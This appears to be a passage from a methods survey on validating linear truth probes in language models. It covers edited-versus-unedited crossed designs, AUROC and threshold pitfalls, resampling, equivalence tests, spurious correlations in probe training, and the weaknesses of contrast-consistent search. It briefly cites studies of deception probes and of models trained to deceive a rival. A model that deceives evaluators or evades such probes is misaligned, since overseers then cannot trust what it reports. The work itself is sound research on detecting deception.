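No single score identifies every kind of probe. F is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, and E is 1 for an edited passage and 0 for an unedited one. The table gives the results for five idealized scores in four cells of equal size. The product F × E represents a disagreement tracker when the model believes the unedited falsehoods, as in C's test.

| Score | AUROC, whole table | AUROC, diagonal | AUROC, off-diagonal | Falsehood, editing fixed | Editing, falsehood fixed | Relative shift |
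|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Undefined |
| −E | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Undefined |
| F + 0.5E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F × E | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

The effect of editing is hardest to detect in the score F + 0.5E, which is 0 for unedited true passages, 0.5 for edited true, 1 for unedited false and 1.5 for edited false. Every false passage scores higher than every true one, so every AUROC for falsehood is 1, even though editing moves the score half as far as falsehood does. Only the AUROC for editing and the relative shift show this effect.

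Random noise makes the weakness easier to see. If the scores in each cell are normally distributed around these values with a standard deviation of 0.25, the off-diagonal AUROC falls to 0.92. The AUROC for the whole table is still 0.98, because only one of its four comparisons is between the two off-diagonal cells.

Borkan and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which a classifier gives slightly higher scores to one group of comments. Their three AUROCs for toxicity were all at least 0.99. The shift appeared only when they compared the group's comments with other comments of the same toxicity. The group's comments scored higher about 92% of the time.

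Mixed scores also occur in practice. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then tested whether they also responded to other things that make a sentence acceptable to readers, such as plausibility. The probes responded to both grammaticality and acceptability, but more strongly to grammaticality.

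A probe that scores text by −E treats unedited text as false. It ranks the off-diagonal cells perfectly, because every false passage there is unedited and every true one is edited. *Decodability Is Not Validity* therefore treats performance on these cells as a stress test that can't validate a probe by itself. The problem shows up in the diagonal cells, where this probe's AUROC is 0.

### Thresholds chosen on diagonal data

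A probe can score every false passage above every true one and still mislabel a whole cell. With the score F + 0.5E, any threshold between 0 and 1.5 separates the diagonal cells (unedited true and edited false), but only a threshold between 0.5 and 1 classifies all four cells correctly. A threshold of 0.3 flags every edited true passage, and a threshold of 1.2 misses every unedited false passage.

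The threshold of 1.2 also makes the probe look as if it tracks disagreement. The probe flags only the edited false cell, so its flag rates are 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent, the same as a perfect disagreement tracker's. Their average scores still differ. Falsehood raises the probe's score, F + 0.5E, by 1 in both unedited and edited text, so the interaction is 0. It raises the tracker's score, F × E, by 0 in unedited text and 1 in edited text, so the interaction is 1. The experimenter should calculate the interaction from raw scores as well as flag rates before concluding that a probe like C tracks disagreement.

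A change of format can shift scores without changing their order. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied probes trained on plain statements to statements inside a chat message. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. But the chat format shifted the scores, so a threshold set on plain text might no longer have been suitable. The paper therefore reports differences between scores.

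Small details in setting the threshold can matter too. *Did you lie?* (2026) tried to replicate a published deception probe whose threshold was supposed to flag 1% of honest responses. The published method averages the scores within each response before setting the threshold, but the released code set it from individual token scores pooled across all responses. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses the probe caught in a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

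Choosing the threshold on development passages from all four cells is safer. If the intended user will have data only from the diagonal cells, the experimenter should also report how the probe performs with a threshold chosen on those cells alone.

### Averages that hide opposite failures

An off-diagonal accuracy of 50% has several possible causes. A probe that flags everything gets every unedited false passage right and every edited true passage wrong. A probe that flags nothing does the reverse, and one that guesses gets half of each right. A disagreement tracker can also score about 50%, as C does. The accuracies in the two off-diagonal cells distinguish these probes, except for the disagreement tracker and the probe that flags nothing, which differ only in the diagonal cells.

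Jayabahu had this problem with models trained to tell the truth to an ally and deceive a rival about a secret bit, a value of 0 or 1. Two of the models each gave rivals the same answer nearly every time. Because the bit varied, their answers were false 46.5% and 53.5% of the time, which made them appear to deceive at random. Splitting the results by the true value of the bit revealed the fixed answers.

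Averaging over topics or kinds of claim can also hide an effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether fine-tuning had changed models' behavior along seven dimensions, such as whether they accept human oversight. In a preliminary run, two dimensions shifted clearly while the overall score did not move. A truth probe could fail on dates, for example, but do well on names and numbers, so it makes sense to report results for each separately.

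Unequal cell sizes cause a related problem. Suppose a dataset has 500 passages in each diagonal cell but only 25 in each off-diagonal cell, because natural falsehoods and careful true edits take a lot of work to obtain. Probe B would label 91% of the passages correctly even though it tracks almost nothing but editing. Scoring each cell separately and then averaging the scores with equal weight prevents this.

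### Resampling by source passage

Several versions of one passage are not independent observations, because they share a topic, a style and most of their words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much this can matter for tests with several questions about the same text. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error was 1.34 points when Miller accounted for the grouping and 0.44 when he treated every question as independent.

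Shared passages make averages less certain but can make differences more precise. If two versions of a set of passages have average scores with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, and the scores of the versions have a correlation of r, then

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If both standard errors are 5 points, the difference has a standard error of 7.1 points when the versions are unrelated and 3.2 points when r is 0.8. Ignoring the grouping would therefore make a probe's overall accuracy look too precise and its edit effect look too uncertain.

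A bootstrap handles both cases:

1. Draw source passages at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Include every version of each passage drawn, as many times as the draw selected it.
3. Recalculate all the scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results for each score as its confidence interval.

Kaplan resamples this way, keeping the six paraphrases of each question together. *Decodability Is Not Validity* does the same with restaurant reviews and their rewritten versions. If several source passages answer the same question or come from the same article, the experimenter should draw the whole group at once.

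This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test passages. A probe trained on other examples might have a different edit effect, so *Decodability Is Not Validity* trained each kind of probe on three samples of the training data.

Kaplan also checks the measurement with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference is noise. An experimenter with a truth probe could similarly split the unedited true passages at random into two groups, label one "edited", and check that the measured edit effect is near zero.

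Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many passages. With 100 independent passages in each cell, probe C's falsehood and edit effects would each have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and its interaction would have a standard error of about 5.4. The larger error would not matter for an interaction as large as 78 points, but it could matter for a small one.

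### Choosing layers on separate data

An experimenter who tests a probe at every layer of a 32-layer model and picks the best has 32 chances to get a good result by luck. Suppose no layer contains any useful information, and each probe's accuracy has a standard error of 5 points around 50%. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 probes would have an accuracy of about 60% on average. Errors at neighboring layers tend to be similar, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the best test result would still overstate the probe's accuracy.

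The remedy is to split the source passages into three sets: one for training the probe, one for choosing the layer and threshold, and one for the final test. All versions of a passage must go into the same set.

Small datasets may not have enough passages to split into three parts. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 prompts, and each activation contained 8,192 numbers, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even if the data contained no signal. The researchers divided the prompts into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. They chose the penalty on large weights by further splitting those four groups, so the test prompts did not influence it.

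To check whether the accuracy could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer. Such a test can show that a probe detects something, but not what it detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The probe was 100% accurate at the best layer (p < 0.0002), but differences in task format explained all of the separation. In a crossed design, a more specific test for an edit effect is to randomly swap the labels "edited" and "unedited" within pairs that share a source passage and a truth value.

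The development data should resemble the test data in format. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B transferred from plain text to chat messages at a late layer but performed at chance on chat messages at layers 24 to 30. Using only plain text to choose a layer might have led to one of the layers that failed.

Retraining the probe for each condition can create differences that a frozen probe doesn't show. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt for one model. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conflict cases, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on held-out ordinary cases. Frozen probes can also do worse than retrained ones, which is another reason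 to report both. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe to a related task, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### Testing whether an edit effect is small

To show that a probe tracks truth, an experimenter has to show that its edit effect is small. A statistically non-significant result doesn't show this, because it can mean either that there is no meaningful effect or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

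Equivalence testing is a recommended way to check whether an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first decides how large an effect would matter, which sets a margin on either side of zero. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin and one below the lower margin. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins.

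Probe A has an edit effect of 6 points. The table shows what an experimenter could conclude from different numbers of independent passages per cell, if the margin were 10 points and the flag rates stayed the same.

| Passages per cell | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −4.6 to 16.6 | −2.9 to 14.9 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 0.7 to 11.3 | 1.6 to 10.4 | Editing has an effect, which may exceed the margin |
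| 400 | 3.4 to 8.6 | 3.8 to 8.2 | Editing has an effect, but it is smaller than the margin |

With 25 passages per cell, the effect is not significantly different from zero, and a careless experimenter might report that editing doesn't matter. With 400, the effect is clearly real but small enough to ignore by the chosen standard.

The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any effect counts as negligible if the margin is wide enough. Tomek and colleagues give no universal rule, but one of their examples suggests an approach. In it, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers want to know whether a change in acidity could be the cause. Earlier work indicates that halving the force would take a change of about 0.3 pH units. If the data rule out a change of more than 0.1, acidity alone cannot explain the loss of force.

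The same reasoning applies to probe A. Its flag rate differs by 90 points between the diagonal cells, so editing would have to change the rate by about 90 points to explain the whole difference. A margin of 30 points is strict enough to reject that explanation, and even 25 passages per cell are enough. Someone who plans to use the probe on edited documents needs a much tighter margin, based on how many false alarms they can accept.

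## Probes trained on correlated and on balanced data

A probe often responds to editing because of its training data. If most true training passages are unedited and most false ones are edited, the probe will usually learn to use signs of editing, even when signs of falsehood alone would classify every passage correctly.

### Why a probe uses a feature it doesn't need

If the truth signal is noisy, a probe trained on correlated data can become more accurate by also using a second signal that usually agrees with the truth signal and corrects some of its errors. But Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use the second signal even when it corrects no errors.

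Their proof concerns the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Once logistic regression has classified every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by moving the boundary farther from the examples. With long enough training and no penalty on large weights, it approaches the direction with the largest margin.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first, t, is positive for true claims, and the second, e, is positive for unedited text.

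| Training passages | t | e | Score from t alone | Score ⅔t + ⅓e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited and true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edited and false | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited and true | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unedited and false | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Both scores classify every passage correctly. With the truth signal t alone, the nearest passages are 1 unit from the boundary. With the blended score, all four kinds of passage are 1.34 units away, so the blend gives the largest margin. Editing a passage moves its blended score half as far as changing its truth value does. A new edited passage that is true but has a weak truth signal, such as t = 0.4, gets a blended score of −0.07, so the probe labels it false.

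The blend has the larger margin because the passages nearest the boundary under t alone are all in the diagonal cells, where editing and falsehood agree. Kumar and colleagues prove that it is enough for the second feature to separate the classes among these nearest passages. If the off-diagonal passages were equally close to the boundary, with t equal to 1 and −1, t alone would give the largest margin. Off-diagonal training passages should therefore be as hard to classify as the diagonal ones.

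Experimenters usually do penalize large weights, which adds another bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the penalty favors features that vary widely. If one feature varies five times as much as another, a weight one-fifth as large has the same effect on the scores. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is only 1/25 as large for the feature that varies more.

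### Difference of means and logistic regression

A difference-of-means probe picks up a correlated feature in a simpler way. Suppose a true claim adds a vector u to the activation and unedited text adds a vector v. Let p be the share of training passages in the diagonal cells, with half of the passages true. Then

average of true passages − average of false passages = u + (2p − 1)v

An ordinary substitution dataset has p = 1 and gives u + v. A dataset with p = 0.9 gives u + 0.8v, and a balanced dataset gives u.

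More data of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but leaves the 0.8 unchanged. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, saw a similar pattern in an image model, where more training images made logistic regression probes more accurate but not difference-of-means probes. They suggest that a few counterexamples have little influence on an average, while logistic regression can move its boundary to fit them.

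Pairing each original with its substitute doesn't remove the effect of editing either. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that on paired data, the difference of means cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. An original and its substitute share a topic and a style, but only the substitute has been edited. Pairing a true edit with a false edit of the same passage would cancel the effect of editing too, provided both edits leave the same traces.

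Even on balanced data, a difference-of-means probe can respond to editing if u and v are not at right angles, because part of u then points along v. Logistic regression can tilt its weights to avoid this interference. Marks and Tegmark consider that tilt a drawback, but it is an advantage for a score that should ignore editing.

A third method estimates u and v together. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a truth probe that models each activation as the sum of a part due to truth and a part due to negation, and keeps only the truth part. An experimenter could replace negation with editing. The method requires some off-diagonal passages, because the diagonal cells determine only the sum u + v. With 90% of passages in the diagonal cells, the two labels correlate at 0.8. The variance of the estimate of u is then 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8, times as large as with balanced data, so the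 experimenter would need about 2.8 times as many passages for the same precision.

### Four targets and their nuisances

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Ayal Klein measured how much language-model probes learn from correlated training data. Each of the paper's four settings has a target that the probe should detect and a nuisance that it should ignore.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance-only edits | Accepted by both judges |
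|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 1,427 | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 1,083 | 68% |

Klein trained each probe on a sample of about 2,000 texts in which the target and nuisance labels agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein trained 70 standard probes for each setting on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These probes used the difference of means, logistic regression or a third linear method, at seven layers, and read the average activation over the whole text.

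Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits, and the language model gpt-oss-120b made the edits for the other settings. In the biographies, it swapped first names, pronouns and other gendered words. In the Amazon reviews, it replaced short phrases, so "doesn't work" became "fails", and "Would recommend" became "I would recommend". Two language models then checked whether each edit had changed only the nuisance.

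The table shows the relative shift, which compares the effect of a nuisance edit with the gap between the target classes. It covers the Qwen probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best. A positive value means the edit moved the score in the direction expected from the training correlation.

| Labels agree in training | Service (food edited) | Occupation (gender edited) | Opinion (negation edited) | Opinion (first person edited) |
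|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 to 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.01 to 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

At 90% agreement, 65 of the 70 occupation probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Yet editing only the person's gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. For the 61 equivalent Gemma probes, the range was 0.11 to 0.33. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had median effects of 0.01 to 0.06.

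Choosing the most accurate probe did not help, since the rank correlation between AUROC and the relative shift ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not help either. Edits to the service opinion strongly shifted the output of all the near-best service probes, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, but the shift from food edits ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

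The two Amazon settings show that a probe can learn to rely on a feature that has no natural connection to the target. Negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones (64% against 30%), while the first person is almost equally common in both (66% and 68%). But when training labels agreed with the feature 90% of the time, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A probe could likewise learn to treat editing as a sign of falsehood even if edited text is no more likely than unedited text to be false in ordinary use.

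Balanced training removed most of the directed effect, but individual scores could still change. For Qwen's service probes, the median relative shift was 0.07, while the median absolute change was 0.25. Overlap between the service and food directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, explains part of the remaining effect. It predicted the relative shift of balanced difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11.

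### How reliable the edits were

The two judges often disagreed about which edits to accept, mainly because the Qwen judge was much stricter. It rejected 28% to 56% of the placebo edits, depending on the dataset, while gpt-oss-120b accepted at least 88%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.06 and 0.55. The judges were also not fully independent of the experiment, because gpt-oss-120b had written most of the edits it judged.

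Only the restaurant reviews had human labels. By those labels, 94% of the edits that both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. The filter also rejected half of the correct edits. On the Amazon reviews, two other language models checked a sample of accepted edits and marked 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong. Many of these had weakened the opinion, for example by changing "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary".

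These flaws affect the size of the shifts more than the comparison between probes. Klein repeated the analysis with every combination of judges and with no filter, and the ranking of the probes stayed similar, with a rank correlation of at least 0.87. But without a filter, the largest shift among near-best service probes rose from 0.89 to 1.15.

The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models. It tests one nuisance variable at a time, so a probe that passes could still respond to something else.

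### Accurate but misaligned concept vectors

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show how well a probe can do without learning its target. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, they trained a probe on ResNet50, an image classifier, and collected images that the probe wrongly identified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with these mistakes as its positive examples.

The training data for the second probes did not contain the target object, yet these probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear together, was 0.44. Some of the similarity between the two kinds of probe comes from the method, because the researchers used the first probe to choose the second probe's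 examples.

A more direct test replaced the background of each test image. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the difference-of-means probes, where 50% is chance. The probes had apparently relied heavily on backgrounds, such as the pasture around a horse. Pasted backgrounds may also make the images look unnatural, so the fall probably overstates this reliance somewhat.

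### What each remedy costs

Balanced training, one of three remedies Klein tested, prevents most of the problem but requires many off-diagonal examples. A balanced set of 2,000 texts has 1,000 of them, while a set with 90% agreement has 200. The best service probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.924 with balanced training and 0.966 with 90% agreement, but this comparison exaggerates how much balancing lowers performance. Each figure comes from test data with the same correlation as the training data, so the second probe raised its score by using the opinion of the food.

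The other two remedies work with correlated training data. One is to choose the probe with the best off-diagonal AUROC on development data. The other is erasure, which removes the nuisance from the activations before training. The table gives the relative shift for the chosen probe after training at 90% agreement, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Setting | Chosen by ordinary AUROC | Chosen by off-diagonal AUROC | Same, with erased probes as candidates |
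|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Off-diagonal selection reduced the average AUROC by at most 0.012, and by at most 0.007 when erased probes were available. The loss in AUROC can be much larger when the nuisance is very helpful on correlated data. In an extra test on toxic comments, the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. For probes that read the last token, off-diagonal selection reduced the shift from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered the AUROC by 0.156. Klein reports this test only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of its edits.

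To find the direction to erase, Klein compared texts that differ in the nuisance but belong to the same target class, so the difference between their averages should contain little of the target. When truth is the target and editing is the nuisance, this means comparing edited with unedited passages separately for true and false claims.

Kumar and colleagues tested another form of erasure, which repeatedly trains a probe to detect the nuisance and removes that probe's direction. When the labels are correlated, the nuisance probe also uses the target, so each step removes part of the target too. They applied this method to classifiers that did not initially use the nuisance. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tested, but not when the labels were uncorrelated. Stopping early could also leave the classifier more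 dependent on the nuisance. In a synthetic test with 80% agreement between the labels, when accuracy began to fall, changing the nuisance moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

Even a correctly estimated nuisance direction may overlap with the target direction. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, as in the restaurant reviews, removing the nuisance direction removes 42% to 69% of the target direction's squared length. The remaining part may still be enough to classify the texts, but noise will affect it more.

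Holstege and colleagues propose a remedy, whitening, that requires no nuisance labels. It rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the advantage of features that vary widely. In a task where the background usually indicates the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. On sentence pairs where negation is the nuisance, it made no significant difference. Whitening helps only if the nuisance varies more than the target, and it can't separate two labels that always agree.

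### Balanced training for truth probes

None of Klein's four targets is truth. The closest evidence comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who tried to repair the truth probe that mostly ranked answers by whether they followed an instruction. They added yes-or-no questions to the training data, with an instruction to always give the wrong answer. Each question appeared with both answers, labeled true or false. In these examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction, and the model assigns it a very low probability.

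When these questions made up a third of the training data, the probe's AUROC on the instruction test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The test used sums and formatting rules, so the probe had not simply memorized the kind of question in its training data. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.885 to 0.976, when the model was playing someone who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. The new questions covered an additional topic, but leaving that topic out made almost no difference.

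In the same study, a different probe in Gemma 4 scored at least 0.99 on all three tests of features that might be confused with truth, but its AUROC in the role-playing test was only 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that some confounding features probably remain unidentified.

Marks and Tegmark got mixed results from training probes on statements together with their opposites. They added negated statements to their city statements because a close association between a city and a country indicates truth in the original statements and falsehood in the negated ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction on the model's answers from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the probes more accurate but reduced the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, and they had no explanation for this.

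### What carries over to edited passages

Probes pick up correlated features for reasons that don't depend on the target, so the same should happen with truth and editing. In an ordinary substitution dataset, the "edited" and "false" labels agree 100% of the time, which is a stronger correlation than any in Klein's study. The dataset has no off-diagonal passages (edited but true, or unedited but false), so researchers can't use it to choose a better probe or estimate the effect of editing separately. Adding even a few hundred such passages would make both possible.

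The size of the effect is harder to predict. At 90% agreement, relative shifts among near-best probes ranged from 0.02 to 0.89 across the four settings and two models. The shifts also depended on which token the probe used. Many truth probes use the last token. When Klein tried this with Qwen, the range widened from 0.09–0.42 to 0.10–0.74 for gender edits and narrowed from 0.11–0.25 to 0.05–0.13 for first-person edits.

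Editing also differs from gender or negation because it is part of a text's history, so a probe can detect it only through the traces it leaves. A training set balanced with name swaps might therefore produce a probe that is unaffected by name swaps but still responds to machine rewriting. Placebo edits are also a less neutral baseline here, because even a synonym swap makes an unedited passage an edited one.

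Even when the training data balance true and false edits, falsehood is still correlated with disagreement with the model. A difference-of-means probe will learn the sum of the falsehood and disagreement directions unless the data also include claims that the model gets wrong.

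## Label-free methods on crossed data

A label-free method finds a truth probe without using true/false labels, usually by looking for consistency between paired inputs. People want such methods for questions that nobody can label reliably. The probe can still end up detecting edited text instead of false text if editing stands out in the activations, even though the training data has no labels that could confound the two.

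### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. One text, x⁺, answers "Yes", and the other, x⁻, answers "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
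3. Subtract the average x⁺ activation from every x⁺ activation, and do the same for x⁻. This normalization removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".
4. Fit a linear probe whose output p is between 0 and 1, by minimizing the average loss over all pairs.
5. Answer each question with the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

The loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

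The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Outputting 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the second term favors probes that bring one of the two probabilities close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the probe gives both texts the same output, the lowest possible loss is 0.2, at an output of 0.4.

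A probe can reach a loss of 0 under this formula by perfectly detecting any feature that is present in one member of each pair and absent from the other, whether or not that feature is truth. The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

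### Pairing an original with its edited copy

With substituted passages, an obvious contrast pair is an original and its edited copy. Suppose again that a true claim adds a vector u to the activation and unedited text adds v. Whatever else the two passages share cancels in the difference:

original − copy = (T₁ − T₂)u + v

T₁ is 1 if the original's claim is true and 0 if it is false, and T₂ is defined the same way for the copy. Editing contributes v to every pair, but truth contributes only when the edit changes whether the claim is true. The table compares a perfect truth probe with a probe that outputs 1 for unedited text and 0 for edited text, before any normalization.

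| Original | Edited copy | Loss of the truth probe | Loss of the editing probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0 | 0 |
| True | True | 2 | 0 |
| False | True | 0 | 0 |
| False | False | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary substitution data contains only the first kind of pair, so both probes have the same loss. Adding harmless edits makes the problem worse, because the editing probe then has the lower loss. If half of the pairs are of the second kind, the truth probe has an average loss of 1 and the editing probe still has 0.

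Normalization changes this if the original is always x⁺, because subtracting each group's average then removes v. In ordinary substitution data, every x⁺ is true and every x⁻ is false, so the subtraction also removes u and leaves little for the probe to detect. Assigning the texts to x⁺ and x⁻ at random preserves both signals, and the table then applies.

A mirrored set, with as many corrections as falsifications, works better. If the original is always x⁺, half of each group is true, so normalization removes v and leaves ½u in one member of each pair and −½u in the other. Truth is then the feature that flips within each pair. This assumes that falsifications and corrections leave the same traces, because normalization removes only the average effect of editing.

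### Appending "true" or "false" to one passage

The other way to make a pair is to take one passage, ask whether its claim is true, and append "true" in one copy and "false" in the other. Both copies then have the same edit status. A simple model of the activation is

activation = g + s(a + t·k + e·m)

The sign s is +1 when the appended word is "true", t is +1 when the claim is true, and e is +1 when the passage is unedited. Each is −1 otherwise. The vector g is everything the passage contributes regardless of which word follows, including direct traces of editing. The vector a is the effect of the appended word, and k represents whether that word is the right verdict on the claim. The vector m represents the exclusive or (XOR) of the word and edit status, so it separates "true" after an unedited passage and "false" after an edited one from the other two combinations.

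Half the difference between the two copies is

a + t·k + e·m

The direct traces of editing have canceled along with the rest of g. Normalization removes a if half of the passages are true and half are unedited. This leaves t·k + e·m, so editing can affect the comparison only through m. A probe that uses the direct traces gives both copies the same output, so its loss can't fall below 0.2, while a probe that uses m can reach 0.

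This is a special case of a theorem by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let h be any property of the questions that is either 0 or 1, and take a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

and its averaged answer is h. If h is 1 for unedited passages, the result is a perfect alteration tracker with a perfect loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can compute this output. In the model above, it can only if m is not zero.

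Their second theorem covers realistic probes, whose outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. If the second term of the loss is symmetric, so that it also rewards outputs near 1, replacing p with 1 − p in both members of any pairs leaves the loss unchanged. So for any probe and any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth.

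In ordinary substitution data, t always equals e, so the two copies differ only along the direction k + m. If k and m are at right angles, a probe along that direction gives a passage the score t|k|² + e|m|². The lengths |k| and |m| in this example are invented.

| Passage | k has length 3, m has length 2 | k has length 2, m has length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited and true | 13 | 13 |
| Edited and false | −13 | −13 |
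| Edited and true | 5 | −5 |
| Unedited and false | −5 | 5 |

The diagonal cells are identical in the two cases. In the off-diagonal cells, one probe gets everything right and the other gets everything wrong, depending on which vector is longer.

The model is only an approximation. It implies that the method should fail when the training claims are all true or all false, because normalization would remove k together with a. Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to math problems. CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well as usual or better when all were incorrect, which surprised them.

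### Whether models represent the combination

In the comments on *Discussion: Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a reader objected that CCS shouldn't be able to learn a feature that both members of a pair share. Farquhar and colleagues replied that the model represents the XOR of the shared feature and the appended word in a separate direction, which normalization doesn't remove. For edited text, this would be the XOR of whether the passage is unedited and whether "true" follows it. They had seen such directions in visualizations that they left out of the paper, but said it was speculation that the "result" holds generally. More normalization wouldn't easily fix the problem, because the intended signal is also an XOR, of the appended word and the right answer.

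*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* followed this up with experiments and found that models linearly represent many XORs of unrelated features, including some with no apparent use. One proposed explanation is interference, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. If so, m could exist without serving a purpose. Several participants in the discussion expected such accidental combinations to be less prominent than features the model uses, which would make m short.

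### Random words and stated opinions

Farquhar and colleagues showed that, in practice, label-free probes can pick up a feature shared by both members of a pair instead of sentiment. They made each pair from two copies of a film review, asking whether it was positive or negative and appending a different answer to each copy. They then added "Banana" to both members of a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both members of the rest. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, label-free probes predicted sentiment well without the extra words. With them, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use the CCS loss mostly did the same. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and the other method sorts those differences into two clusters.

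The random word plays the same role in this experiment as edit status does in the second way of pairing, but it is a much more prominent feature. The probes read the last token, which came at or right after "Banana" or "Shed", whereas a swapped name is usually many tokens earlier.

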